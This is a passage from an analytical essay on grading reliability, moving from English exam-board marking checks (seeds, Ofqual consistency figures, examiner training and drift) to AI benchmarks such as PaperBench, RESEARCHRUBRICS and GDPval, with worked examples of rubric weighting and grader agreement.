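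Checks on paper marking are slower, because markers have to send samples to a team leader. But unlike seeds, they let the board take two marks off every script a person marked if that marker is consistently two marks too generous. Markers usually get no feedback on the first sample, because it could make them stricter halfway through, and then no single adjustment would correct all their scripts.

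### How often the grade matches a senior examiner's

Seeds also provide data on how consistently examiners mark. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (Ofqual, November 2018), used 16.4 million marking records from summer 2017, covering 453 exam components (mostly single papers) in 19 subjects. About 198,000 of the records came from double marking and the rest from seeds.

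The researchers estimated the likely error in a candidate's total mark without having whole sets of scripts re-marked. For each question, they took the difference between the marker's mark and the "definitive" mark set by senior examiners. They then added up the averages and, separately, the variances of these differences across all the questions a candidate answers, and used the results to calculate how often the error would move a candidate across a grade boundary.

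Suppose errors in the total mark are normally distributed, with no overall bias and a standard deviation of 3 marks. The chance that a script receives the definitive grade then depends on how wide the grade is and where the script falls within it.

| Definitive mark | Grades 10 marks wide | Grades 20 marks wide |
|---|---|---|
| In the middle of a grade | 90% | over 99% |
| One mark above the lower boundary | 63% | 63% |
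| Average, if scripts are spread evenly | 76% | 88% |

The same marking therefore looks better when each grade covers more marks, as happens when a paper spreads candidates out. Grade width also explains how markers can stay within tolerance and still change many grades, since an error of 4 marks may be acceptable on a seed but enough to cross a grade boundary.

The results varied widely by subject. In the table below, the figures for single papers are means, and those for whole qualifications are medians over the smaller number of qualifications with complete data. The researchers give the qualification figures for mathematics and for English language and literature. Sherwood, in *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong*, read the other two off their chart.

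| Subject | Definitive grade, single paper | Definitive grade, whole qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Economics | 0.58 | about 0.74 |
| History | 0.51 | about 0.56 |
| English language and literature | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Mathematics papers consist mostly of questions worth a few marks each, with answers that are right or wrong. An essay can carry many marks, and two competent examiners may weigh its strengths differently. Candidates are more likely to get the definitive grade for a whole qualification than for a single paper because marking errors in opposite directions partly cancel, as they do in a benchmark's average. In every subject, the chance of getting the definitive grade or one next to it was at least 0.95.

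Sherwood, a consultant and critic of the system, weighted the subjects by their number of candidates and concluded that about a quarter of all grades are wrong. According to Tes' *Need to know* (2018), Ofqual disputed the word "wrong", arguing that a sociology answer with a definitive mark of 18 out of 25 might deserve 17 or 19 just as well, and that the analysis cannot separate such differences from mistakes. Ofqual has a point about individual marks, but it doesn't address Sherwood's real complaint that some candidates would have received a different grade from another marker.

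Sherwood treats the 74% for economics as the chance that any two examiners would give the same grade, but the study compares ordinary markers with the definitive mark. Two ordinary markers, each making independent errors, would agree with each other less often. With the 10-mark grades above, average agreement would fall from 76% to about 66%.

The figures also depend on which answers the boards chose as seeds. They would be higher if the seeds were easy to mark or if markers remembered them. Rhead and colleagues had to assume that the seeds were a fair sample. Sherwood points out in *Exam marking consistency* that Ofqual has published subject figures of this kind only once. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the figures have improved since 2017.

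### Does training improve agreement?

Boards put a great deal of work into standardisation, but experiments have found little benefit from the meetings themselves. Raikes, Fidler and Gill (2010), in *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?*, randomly assigned 24 psychology examiners, half of them new to the job, to train with or without a meeting. All of them marked a first batch of short answers and essays. They then studied an explanation of the mark scheme, marked practice answers, compared their marks with a team leader's and discussed the results by phone. The group assigned to a meeting also attended one in Cambridge. Everyone then marked a second batch, matched to the first.

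On nearly every question, marks moved closer to the team leader's whether or not the examiner attended the meeting. Attending helped slightly on two-mark questions but not on essays, where the new examiners who stayed at home improved more. Marking also improved on similar questions that the training had not covered. The researchers take this as evidence that examiners learned something general, but practice alone might explain it, because every group was trained.

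On one four-mark question, however, marks were further from the team leader's after training than before, and the meeting made this worse for new examiners. Raikes and colleagues call the question anomalous, but the result is still a reason to test graders after training, one criterion at a time, instead of assuming that the training worked.

How much a meeting helps examiners seems to depend on their experience. In *What makes marking reliable?*, Baird, Greatorex and Bell (2004) report two experiments in which neither example scripts with feedback nor discussion among examiners made marking more reliable. But the examiners in the discussion experiment were already experienced. Raikes and colleagues cite a mathematics and physics study in which graduates who had never taught or marked gained far more from a meeting than experienced examiners did, at least on questions that required more complex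 judgement.

Examples can still change how strictly people mark. *Tools for the trade*, a paper on research by two of the boards, reports that English examiners marked more severely when their example scripts came from the middle of a level in the mark scheme than when they came from its lowest marks. An evaluator who adds examples to a rubric therefore changes the standard, even if the wording of the criteria stays the same.

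The finding about meetings also holds outside England. Raczynski (2014) randomly assigned 66 essay markers, all of whom scored the same 50 essays, to group training or to training at their own pace. The cheaper self-paced training worked just as well. But in Ofqual's *Quality of Marking Qualitative Research Study* (2014), examiners said that online training gave them less chance to discuss unexpected readings of a question, and that senior examiners lost a source of feedback from practising teachers. Meetings may do more to improve the criteria than to improve agreement with a reference mark, but these experiments did not measure improvements to the criteria.

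### How markers drift

Raikes and colleagues tested their examiners only once after training, so evidence on how long the effect lasts comes mostly from studies of ordinary marking. In England, markers' accuracy seems to stay steady over a marking period. *Rater accuracy and training group effects in Expert- and Supervisor-based monitoring systems* (Baird, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) cites two studies that found very little change between markers' early and late work. However, boards keep checking markers throughout, so this steadiness can't be attributed to the initial training alone.

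Markers' severity can shift even when their accuracy looks stable. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, followed markers of an essay over five periods and found that they drifted towards the mean. This drift makes markers agree more, whether or not the mean is the right standard.

Over shorter spans, markers seem to judge each answer partly against the previous one. Davis (2014) found small but significant correlations between the scores that markers gave to one test taker and the next. Evaluators can limit this effect by shuffling the models' outputs, so that no model always follows a strong one. Tiredness may also affect scoring. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, compared 72 markers of spoken English under four shift patterns and found that accuracy was high overall but varied.

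Marking drift from one year's test to the next may be too small to matter for totals. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that mathematics marking stayed fairly stable, while essay markers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a student's result was less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points. In a benchmark that reports each trait separately, these opposite shifts would not cancel out.

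### Agreement with whom?

All these checks compare a marker's marks with someone else's, so it matters how that other person arrived at theirs. Baird and colleagues compared two kinds of check on 567 A-level markers in 110 teams, using 2003 data. In one, markers scored photocopied scripts without seeing the principal examiner's marks, and in the other, supervisors re-marked scripts while able to see the marker's marks. Where the mark scheme called for a single overall judgement, the median gap was 2.7% of the available marks in the first check and 2.0% in the second. Seeing the marks probably swayed the supervisors, though the two checks also used different scripts.

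Accuracy varied more between teams than between markers within a team. In the check against the principal examiner, team membership accounted for 16% of the unexplained variation in accuracy, and individual markers for 6%. Comparing markers only with their teammates would have missed much of this variation. The researchers suggest that supervisors had created their own scoring cultures during training.

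The principal examiner can also be wrong. *Which is better*, a Cambridge study of experienced and inexperienced markers, notes that the monitoring and Ofqual's statistics implicitly treat the principal examiner's marks as absolutely correct. Boards keep no formal record of who set the definitive mark for each seed, and their systems store only one mark even where several would be defensible. Rhead and colleagues accept that a definitive mark may be wrong when it differs from the mark that markers give most often. If most graders fail a seed, an evaluator should therefore recheck it before stopping them from grading.

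Checking markers against seeds won't catch an error that everyone shares. If a history mark scheme gives no credit for a sound argument that the senior team didn't foresee, a well-trained marker will give it none either, and the marker's scores will still match the seeds perfectly.

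## Rubrics written with the authors of research papers: PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate 20 machine learning papers. Researchers who wrote those papers helped write the rubrics. Examination boards treat the principal examiner's marks as the standard because somebody has to set one, and for a replication the obvious person is a researcher who wrote the paper.

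The agent receives a paper but never sees the rubric. It has to write all the code for the paper's experiments from scratch, plus one script that runs everything. It may browse the web but may not use the paper's original code or anyone else's replication. When it finishes, the evaluators copy its work to a clean machine and run the script there, so they can distinguish results that the code produces from numbers the agent typed in.

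Starace and colleagues broke the 20 replications down into 8,316 requirements, because a single verdict on whether the agent had replicated the paper would nearly always have been "no" and would not have shown where the work went wrong.

### Choosing papers and writing their rubrics

The researchers started with the papers that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had selected for special presentation in 2024. They used GPT-4o to filter out unsuitable papers, such as those that were pure theory, needed several machines or new data from people, or gave too little detail to replicate. They also dropped papers if at least three quarters of the authors had affiliations, such as certain commercial laboratories, that made cooperation unlikely. They picked papers at random from the rest, read them, and wrote to authors until 20 had agreed to help, which took 42 requests.

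Each filter has a practical reason, but together they favour clearly described work that runs on one machine. A high score is therefore weaker evidence about research that needs a large computing cluster, including training the largest models.

Two research engineers drafted each rubric and revised it over several rounds of internal review. One of the paper's authors then checked it under a formal agreement, often over several more rounds. The author's clarifications of ambiguous passages went into an addendum, which also lists the parts of the paper the agent can ignore. The agent receives the addendum along with the paper, so it does not lose points for wrong guesses about details the paper left out. Some papers have a second addendum with reference information for the grader only.

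Each rubric took many tens of hours of work, spread over several weeks. The researchers found it hard to train other people to write rubrics to their standard, and o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, could not write a reliable one by itself. (More recently, Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, reported that an automated grader with generated rubrics agreed with human assessments of replications.)

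The rounds with the author tested the rubric against the paper. Starace and colleagues do not describe revising it after reading agents' attempts, although participants in the EvalGen study discovered many of their criteria while reading outputs. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of 93 replication tasks in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, adds this step. Before freezing a rubric, experts used it to score a successful, a partly successful and an invalid attempt, and corrected it if it gave credit incorrectly.

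### How the score passes up the tree

A PaperBench rubric is a tree. The top node is the requirement that the agent has replicated the paper's core contributions, and each contribution has a branch below it. The engineers divided the branches into single requirements, called leaves, stopping when they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. The grader judges only the leaves and marks each one met or not met.

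The 8,316 leaves are of three types. Code Development leaves (3,674) test whether the code looks correct, Execution leaves (4,076) test whether a step ran, and Result Match leaves (566) test whether the output agrees with the paper. Result Match is the smallest group, even though the purpose of a replication is to agree with the paper. Starace and colleagues included the other two types so that an agent could earn partial credit for progress toward a result.

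Every leaf and branch has a weight, set by hand, for its importance relative to its siblings, meaning the other items directly under the same parent. The weight is not meant to reflect difficulty. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

parent's score = sum of (child's weight × child's score) / sum of children's weights

Suppose a paper claims that a new procedure can shrink a neural network with almost no loss of accuracy. Its rubric has two branches, Method with weight 2 and Experiment with weight 3, and an agent's submission gets these verdicts:

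| Branch | Leaf | Weight | Share of total score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Code implements the shrinking procedure | 3 | 30% | met |
| Method | Code uses the paper's settings | 1 | 10% | not met |
| Experiment | Code measures accuracy before and after | 1 | 15% | met |
| Experiment | The measurement runs | 1 | 15% | met |
| Experiment | Accuracy falls by less than one point | 2 | 30% | not met |

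Method scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.75, and Experiment scores (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.50. The whole submission scores (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.50) / 5 = 0.60, or 60%.

Suppose the paper's author thinks the final result matters much more and raises the weight of the last leaf from 2 to 8. Experiment then scores 2 / 10 = 0.20, and the total becomes (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.20) / 5 = 0.42. The submission's score drops from 60% to 42%, although the verdicts haven't changed.

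The number of leaves can have the same effect as a weight. If the engineers replace "the measurement runs" with ten leaves, one per dataset, each with a weight of 1, a submission that runs all ten scores 11 / 13 on Experiment and 81% overall. If they put the ten leaves under a new parent with a weight of 1, the score stays at 60%. So a more detailed rubric can unintentionally give more weight to whatever is easiest to list.

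PaperBench's rubrics range from 69 to 1,963 leaves. In the largest, 1,815 of the leaves concern execution. The headline score is an average over the 20 papers, so each paper counts equally, however many leaves its rubric has. Starace and colleagues answer the objection that 20 papers are too few by pointing to the thousands of requirements in the rubrics. But the leaves for one paper depend on the same code and often fail together, so they are much weaker evidence than thousands of separate tasks would be.

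### Checking the automated grader

In early trials, expert graders needed tens of hours per paper, so Starace and colleagues built an automated grader. For each leaf of the rubric, it gives a language model the paper, the requirement and the most relevant files from the submission, and prompts the model to judge whether the submission meets the requirement.

PaperBench tested its automated grader on partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and some adapted from the papers' original code. People graded every leaf of the rubrics by hand, and the researchers treated those verdicts as correct. Random verdicts had an F1 score of 0.49. The automated grader reached 0.83 with OpenAI's o3-mini, for about $66 per submission, and 0.84 with o1, for $830.

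With o3-mini as the grader, F1 varied by kind of leaf: 0.94 for results, 0.82 for execution and 0.72 for code. Comparing a number with the one in the paper is easier than reading code and deciding whether it would work. The grader was least accurate on the code leaves, where the first results showed agents earning most of their points.

Starace and colleagues call the grader "a reasonable stand-in for a human judge". They don't report how often two people agree on these leaves, so it is unclear how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the grader and how much from the human verdicts. People may disagree as much when judging someone else's research code as they do when marking a history essay.

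### The first results and the scores now

The table gives some of the original results, in per cent. The first two rows come from the main experiment, in which agents had up to 12 hours per paper. In the third, o1 had to use all its time and was told to work step by step.

| | Whole rubric | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
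| o1, made to use all its time | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored highest, at 21.0%. Almost all of its points were for code that looked right, and it replicated hardly any results. The breakdown is more useful than the total here because it shows that the model's weakness was in getting the code to run and produce the paper's findings.

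The models' ranking depended on the setup. The step-by-step instructions nearly doubled o1's score but lowered Claude's to 16.1%. Scores on individual papers could also vary a lot between runs. With the same instructions, o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% on one paper, but the averages over 20 papers were much steadier.

For the human baseline, the researchers recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in machine learning. They made three independent attempts at each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers with 48-hour attempts, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour, and people overtook it after about 24 hours. The comparison somewhat favours the people because it sets their best attempts against o1's average.

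Even the best human attempts earned only 8.9% of the credit for results. The participants may have run out of time, or the requirements may be too strict. Nobody can tell which, because the benchmark has no reference solution known to meet every requirement. Starace and colleagues don't expect even the original authors' code to get full marks, since they found that such code was often incomplete or had bugs. In contrast, Wu and colleagues admitted a replication task only after an expert had completed it.

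Newer models have scored much higher on Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code leaves and doesn't run the code. In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published Code-Dev scores of 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These scores are comparable to o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev in 2025, not to the 21.0% or the human 41.4%.

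The improvement is still very large, but the scores near the top are hard to interpret. Qwen used Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader and does not report checking its grades against human grades. Above 90%, much of the difference between models could come from mistakes in the grading or the rubrics. The papers and most of their authors' code have also been online since 2024, and Starace and colleagues warned that future models might have learned solutions in training.

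OpenAI uses a third version, which contains ten of the 20 papers, chosen because they need little external data. In its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025), OpenAI reports its best result to that date on this version. Scores from the three versions are all reported as PaperBench, so readers have to check which papers and leaves a score covers.

The newer benchmark suggests that agents still find it harder to confirm results than to write and run code. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best average rubric score, 59.08%. It earned 73% of the credit for setting up the scientific model, 69% for execution and 53% for validating the paper's claim. They count a replication as complete only if it scores above 90%, and GPT-6 Astra completed 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98%). None of the ten systems tested produced a complete replication for 71 of the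 tasks.

### Two verdicts or three

PaperBench's graders mark each leaf as met or not met, and partial credit comes from the tree. Graders could instead give partial credit on a single criterion. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, on reports from "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long answers. Their benchmark has 101 questions and 2,593 criteria. People wrote all the criteria, and two other reviewers checked each question's set.

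The criteria have weights from −5 to +5. A negative weight subtracts points when a report contains a specified fault, so a criterion such as "tells the tenant to hold back rent" could have lowered the lease letter's score if someone had thought to include it. A satisfied criterion counts for its full weight, a partially satisfied one for half, and an unsatisfied one for nothing. The score is the total divided by the sum of the positive weights.

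Sharma and colleagues compared the verdicts of three AI models with those of nine people who graded 303 reports. Agreement, measured by macro F1, was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three grading levels and rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 with two. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad.

However, they got the two-level verdicts by counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". An invented set of 100 verdicts shows how much this can do by itself:

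| | AI: satisfied | AI: partially | AI: not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: satisfied** | 37 | 10 | 3 |
| **Person: partially** | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| **Person: not** | 4 | 7 | 14 |

The person and the AI model agree on 59 verdicts, and macro F1 is 0.54. Merging the last two levels, "partially" and "not", turns the 15 disagreements between those levels into agreements. The graders then agree on 74 verdicts, and macro F1 rises to 0.74, although neither has changed any judgements.

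Some of the gain also comes from chance. Random verdicts in the right proportions would get a macro F1 of 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two. The AI graders averaged about 0.55 and 0.73, which is roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement with three levels and a little under half with two. Some improvement remains after allowing for chance, but it means that the graders found "satisfied or not?" easier to agree on than "partially or not at all?". It is no evidence that anyone graded more accurately.

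An easier question may still be better if the distinction it loses doesn't matter. Sharma and colleagues can point out that the three systems ranked in the same order under both schemes, with Google's first, OpenAI's second and Perplexity's third. But three systems are a weak test, and the scores have uses besides ranking. A system that mentions a treatment's side effects too briefly needs different work from one that leaves them out, and the two-level scheme gives both a zero. That scheme also lowered every system's score by 6 to 8 points, so scores from the two schemes should not be compared.

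A better experiment would have people regrade the reports with only two options, then check which scheme's scores better predict an independent judgement of the reports. Until someone does that, it is safer to split a criterion that often gets "partially" into two yes-or-no criteria, as PaperBench does. For example, "mentions side effects" and "says how common they are" keep the distinction and leave less to interpretation.

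The wording of criteria also affects agreement. In the two-level scheme, agreement was 1 to 3 points higher when criteria included short examples of what would count. It fell by about 20 points when a language model expanded the criteria.

### What a detailed rubric misses

One leaf in PaperBench requires code that sorts a reward into 32 bins by rescaling it, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. An agent that groups the values differently and gets the same final result fails that leaf. This is a reasonable way to test whether the agent followed the paper but a less reasonable way to test whether it can do research, and OpenAI's system card lists PaperBench among its tests of AI self-improvement.

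In the earlier example of the network-shrinking paper, a second agent invents its own procedure, and accuracy falls by less than one point, as the paper claimed. This agent fails both Method leaves but meets all three Experiment leaves, so it scores 60%, the same as the agent that coded the paper's procedure but couldn't reproduce the result. The rubric cannot record that the second agent may have found something new.

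Wu and colleagues partly address this by having experts list acceptable alternative methods in advance, but that covers only the methods the experts can foresee. Another option is to score the result, whatever method produced it. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a Berkeley benchmark that deletes the key code from a published project and has an agent try to write a better version. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 28 of 48 tasks. Professionals who compare finished work without a rubric, as in OpenAI's GDPval, can also credit an approach that nobody expected.

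Long lists of requirements may also reward longer answers. Among the deep research reports, longer ones from Google's and OpenAI's systems tended to score somewhat higher (correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28). Sharma and colleagues think this is mainly because longer reports cover more criteria, but they acknowledge that they would need to compare reports with the same content at different lengths to be sure.

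Detailed rubrics can also count one fault several times. If an agent never writes the code that measures accuracy, the measurement can't run and there is no result to match, so the agent fails three leaves and loses 60% of the score for one omission. The rubrics list later steps after the earlier ones they depend on, but don't record which leaf depends on which. Starace and colleagues suggest adding those links in future. An evaluator could then report the first failure in each chain separately from its consequences.

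Wu and colleagues test for part of this problem by corrupting one item in a valid submission and checking that only the leaves that depend on it lose credit. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) covers 39 replications in the social and behavioural sciences. It keeps a yes-or-no outcome alongside 3,128 smaller checkpoints, so anyone who doubts the partial credit can look at the outcome alone.

The weights depend on personal judgment more than any other part of a rubric. Only one author of each paper checked its rubric, and a co-author might have ranked the contributions differently. Starace and colleagues accept that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid", but they don't report how much the scores would change under any of them. The change could be large, judging by the coding tasks for which one AI model drafted three separate rubrics.

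An evaluator can test the weights without grading anything again. The verdicts on the leaves stay the same, so the evaluator only has to recalculate the scores with equal weights, or with weights from a second author. In the network-shrinking example, the two agents tie at 60% under the original weights. If the weight of the final result rises from 2 to 8, the first agent drops to 42% and the second stays at 60%. If a ranking depends on the weights in this way, the evaluator should publish both versions.

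## Professionals compare finished work: GDPval

GDPval is a benchmark of professional work that OpenAI released in September 2025. Its name comes from gross domestic product (GDP), because the tasks belong to occupations in the largest sectors of the US economy. For each task, a grader from the relevant occupation compares two finished pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional, and judges which is better. PaperBench's designers, by contrast, spent weeks on each rubric before anyone could grade a replication.

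One task in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is for a touring band's audio technician. The model must draw a one-page stage plot showing where five musicians, their amplifiers, microphones and monitor speakers go, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. A grader could easily check the numbering with a rubric. It is harder to write down in advance what makes a plot clear enough for a stage crew, but an experienced technician can probably tell which of two plots is clearer.

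### From the economy to 1,320 tasks

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists only four for retail trade, so there are 44 occupations in total.

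GDPval used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the duties that make up each occupation, to decide which occupations were mainly digital. GPT-4o labelled each duty as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its duties were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. GDPval then assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, which produced some odd results, such as private detectives representing retail trade.

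Professionals then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished piece of work that serves as the reference solution. The full set has 30 tasks per occupation. OpenAI published the requests and files for five tasks per occupation, 220 in all, and bases its scores on those. Half of the 220 would take a professional five hours or more.

GDPval also matches its tasks to O\*NET's duties, so readers can check the coverage. The 220 tasks touch 26 of 41 broad work activities but only 208 of 1,470 duties, or 14%. The benchmark leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on extensive unwritten know-how. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can do self-contained pieces of these jobs, but much weaker evidence that it could do a whole job.

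### Writers, reviewers and graders

OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years' experience in their occupation; the average was 14 years. Candidates needed a record of promotion and management responsibility, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. About one applicant in ten qualified. In the later conference version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues add that all the professionals earned at least $40 an hour and most were based in the US, the UK or Canada.

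Before contributing, each writer completed a practice task and revised it until an experienced reviewer approved it. A model then flagged possible problems in the real tasks, such as a task that looked like five minutes' work. After that, people reviewed each of the 1,320 tasks at least three times, and five times on average. A generalist checked that the task met the project's rules. Someone from the same occupation checked that it was realistic and that a colleague could do it with the materials supplied. A third reviewer then worked with the writer until the task was good enough.

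The researchers chose the first reviewers from the writers whose tasks were consistently good, and the best reviewers found and trained others. This is an efficient way to pass on a standard, but it may also pass on the researchers' tastes, much as exam supervisors seem to have created scoring cultures in their teams.

The training covered grading standards, with examples and common errors, and staff watched for rushed or careless work. Patwardhan and colleagues don't describe any check like an exam board's seeds, which would have shown whether each grader kept to the shared standard.

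### A working year for one model

The grader receives the request, the reference files and the unlabelled pieces of work, ranks them and explains the ranking in writing. Each comparison gives the model a win, a tie or a loss, and the headline score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, shows only the share of wins by default. With 3 wins, 1 tie and 5 losses, a model scores 44% on the first measure and 33% on the second. A model that tied every time would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

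Each model produced three outputs per task, and three people graded each output:

220 tasks × 3 outputs × 3 graders = 1,980 comparisons

A comparison took over an hour on average, so scoring one model takes about a year of one person's work, and OpenAI scored seven models. The first time a grader saw a task, the comparison took 109 minutes, worth $86 at median wages. At that pace, scoring one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000, although graders are probably faster on tasks they have already seen.

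The 1,980 verdicts give less precision than the same number of independent verdicts would, because the nine on each task concern the same request and the same professional's work. A score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 2 points either way if all the verdicts were independent, and nearly 7 points if the nine on each task always agreed. The actual margin is somewhere in between. Scores for single occupations are far less certain because each is based on five tasks.

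### The first scores, and how far graders agreed

The middle column below gives some of the 2025 results. They include ties, although TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reported them from OpenAI's chart as wins. The last column estimates how often two graders would have agreed by chance, and is not in the paper.

| Model | Wins or ties | Agreement by chance |
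|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.4% | 78% |
| o3 | 34.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 50% |

Patwardhan and colleagues report that two experts agreed 71% of the time, and that OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. They count a verdict for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a verdict for the professional as 0, and then calculate

agreement = average of (1 − |first verdict − second verdict|).

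Opposite verdicts therefore count as no agreement, and a win against a tie counts as half.

The researchers don't report how often graders would agree by chance, but it can be calculated. If there are no ties and two graders each prefer the model's work at random in a share *p* of comparisons, they agree in *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of them. For GPT-4o that is 0.124² + 0.876² = 0.78, because each grader prefers the professional's work 87.6% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models and explain it by how easy their outputs are to tell apart from a person's, but some of that agreement is due to chance.

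Chance agreement averages about 59% over the four models in the table. The experts got a little over a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the automated grader got about a sixth of the way. This estimate is rough because it leaves out three models and assumes that the automated grader prefers models' work as often as people do, but it makes the five-point gap between the experts and the grader look much less reassuring. The researchers decided against kappa because their verdicts are ordered, although weighted versions of kappa can handle ordered verdicts.

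### Recognisable styles and missing context

The comparison was meant to be blind, so OpenAI removed model names from the files. It didn't change the style or content, though, and graders could probably recognise some outputs. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader who recognised a model might rate its work lower out of dislike or higher because of its reputation. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report whether this affected the scores. They could have checked by asking graders to guess the source after each verdict, then comparing the verdicts where the guess was right with the rest.

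The requests also contain more detail than a client or manager would usually give. To measure the effect, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, removing details such as where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled especially to work out the context. The researchers don't report having professionals redo the tasks from the shortened requests, so the test doesn't show whether a person would have coped better.

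### Sorting the reasons for a loss

Graders' written explanations can help develop criteria. Patwardhan and colleagues read the explanations, identified three broad categories of failure, and had a model sort all the explanations into these categories and then into narrower ones. The following percentages of each model's samples come from adding up the narrower categories.

| Kind of failure | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
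|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not following instructions | 8.5 | 10.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |
| Poor formatting or unusable files | 3.5 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Factual errors | 2.7 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The narrower kinds are specific enough for a developer to act on. For example, Gemini left out a requested file in 7.8% of samples, compared with 1.8% for Claude.

But the labels cover only 15% of Claude's samples and 18% of GPT-5's, although these models lost 52% and 61% of their comparisons, so most losses have no recorded reason. The explanation for GPT-5's losses also changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 lost mainly through formatting errors and had the fewest problems with instructions. In the table, which comes from the later version, GPT-5 fails to follow instructions more often than it makes formatting errors, and more often than Claude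 does. The researchers had let graders judge without fixed criteria, and then had trouble settling on criteria to explain those judgements.

Losses also vary in severity. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they rated the model's work as bad or catastrophic in about 29% of them (catastrophic in about 3%), usable but weaker than the professional's in about 48%, and better than the professional's in 23%.

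If those ratings hold for all of GPT-5's losses, about 18% of its outputs were unfit for use (0.61 × 0.29). GPT-5 scores 39% when its work must be at least as good as the professional's, but it would score about 82% if the work only had to be usable, assuming that no unusable output won or tied.

The difference carries over into the economics. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how long a task takes if a professional tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result for 109 minutes, and does the whole job in 404 minutes whenever the model loses. The model itself takes about 4 minutes:

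4 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. If the professional redid only the 18% that were unfit for use, the time would fall to about 186 minutes, making the work 2.2 times as fast as without the model. Neither figure accounts for the consequences of a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

### Scores since 2025

Models overtook the professionals on this measure within months. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, according to Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025). In 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Small gaps in that table deserve little weight, because GPT-5.5 Pro scores lower than GPT-5.5 here, at 82.3%, but beats it on several of the other benchmarks.

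Training on these or similar tasks may explain some of the rise. The 220 requests have been public since 2025, and OpenAI found that it could raise the score of an experimental version of GPT-5 by training it further.

Few organisations can pay for a working year of expert grading per model, so others use automated graders. OpenAI's grader, based on GPT-5, compares the two pieces of work using a rubric that experts wrote for the task. It can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including those that require internet access. It also agrees less with experts when grading the stronger OpenAI models, possibly because models often favour their own outputs.

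Inspect Evals' *GDPval*, part of an open-source collection of evaluations, shows how far an automated score can differ from the official one. Its developers ran GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, and OpenAI's automated grader gave the outputs 47.3%, with a margin of 6.2 points. The official leaderboard lists 34.6% for the same model and setting. The grader may have scored the outputs too high, but the developers had also given the model different tools, so it is unclear how much of the 13-point gap comes from the grading.

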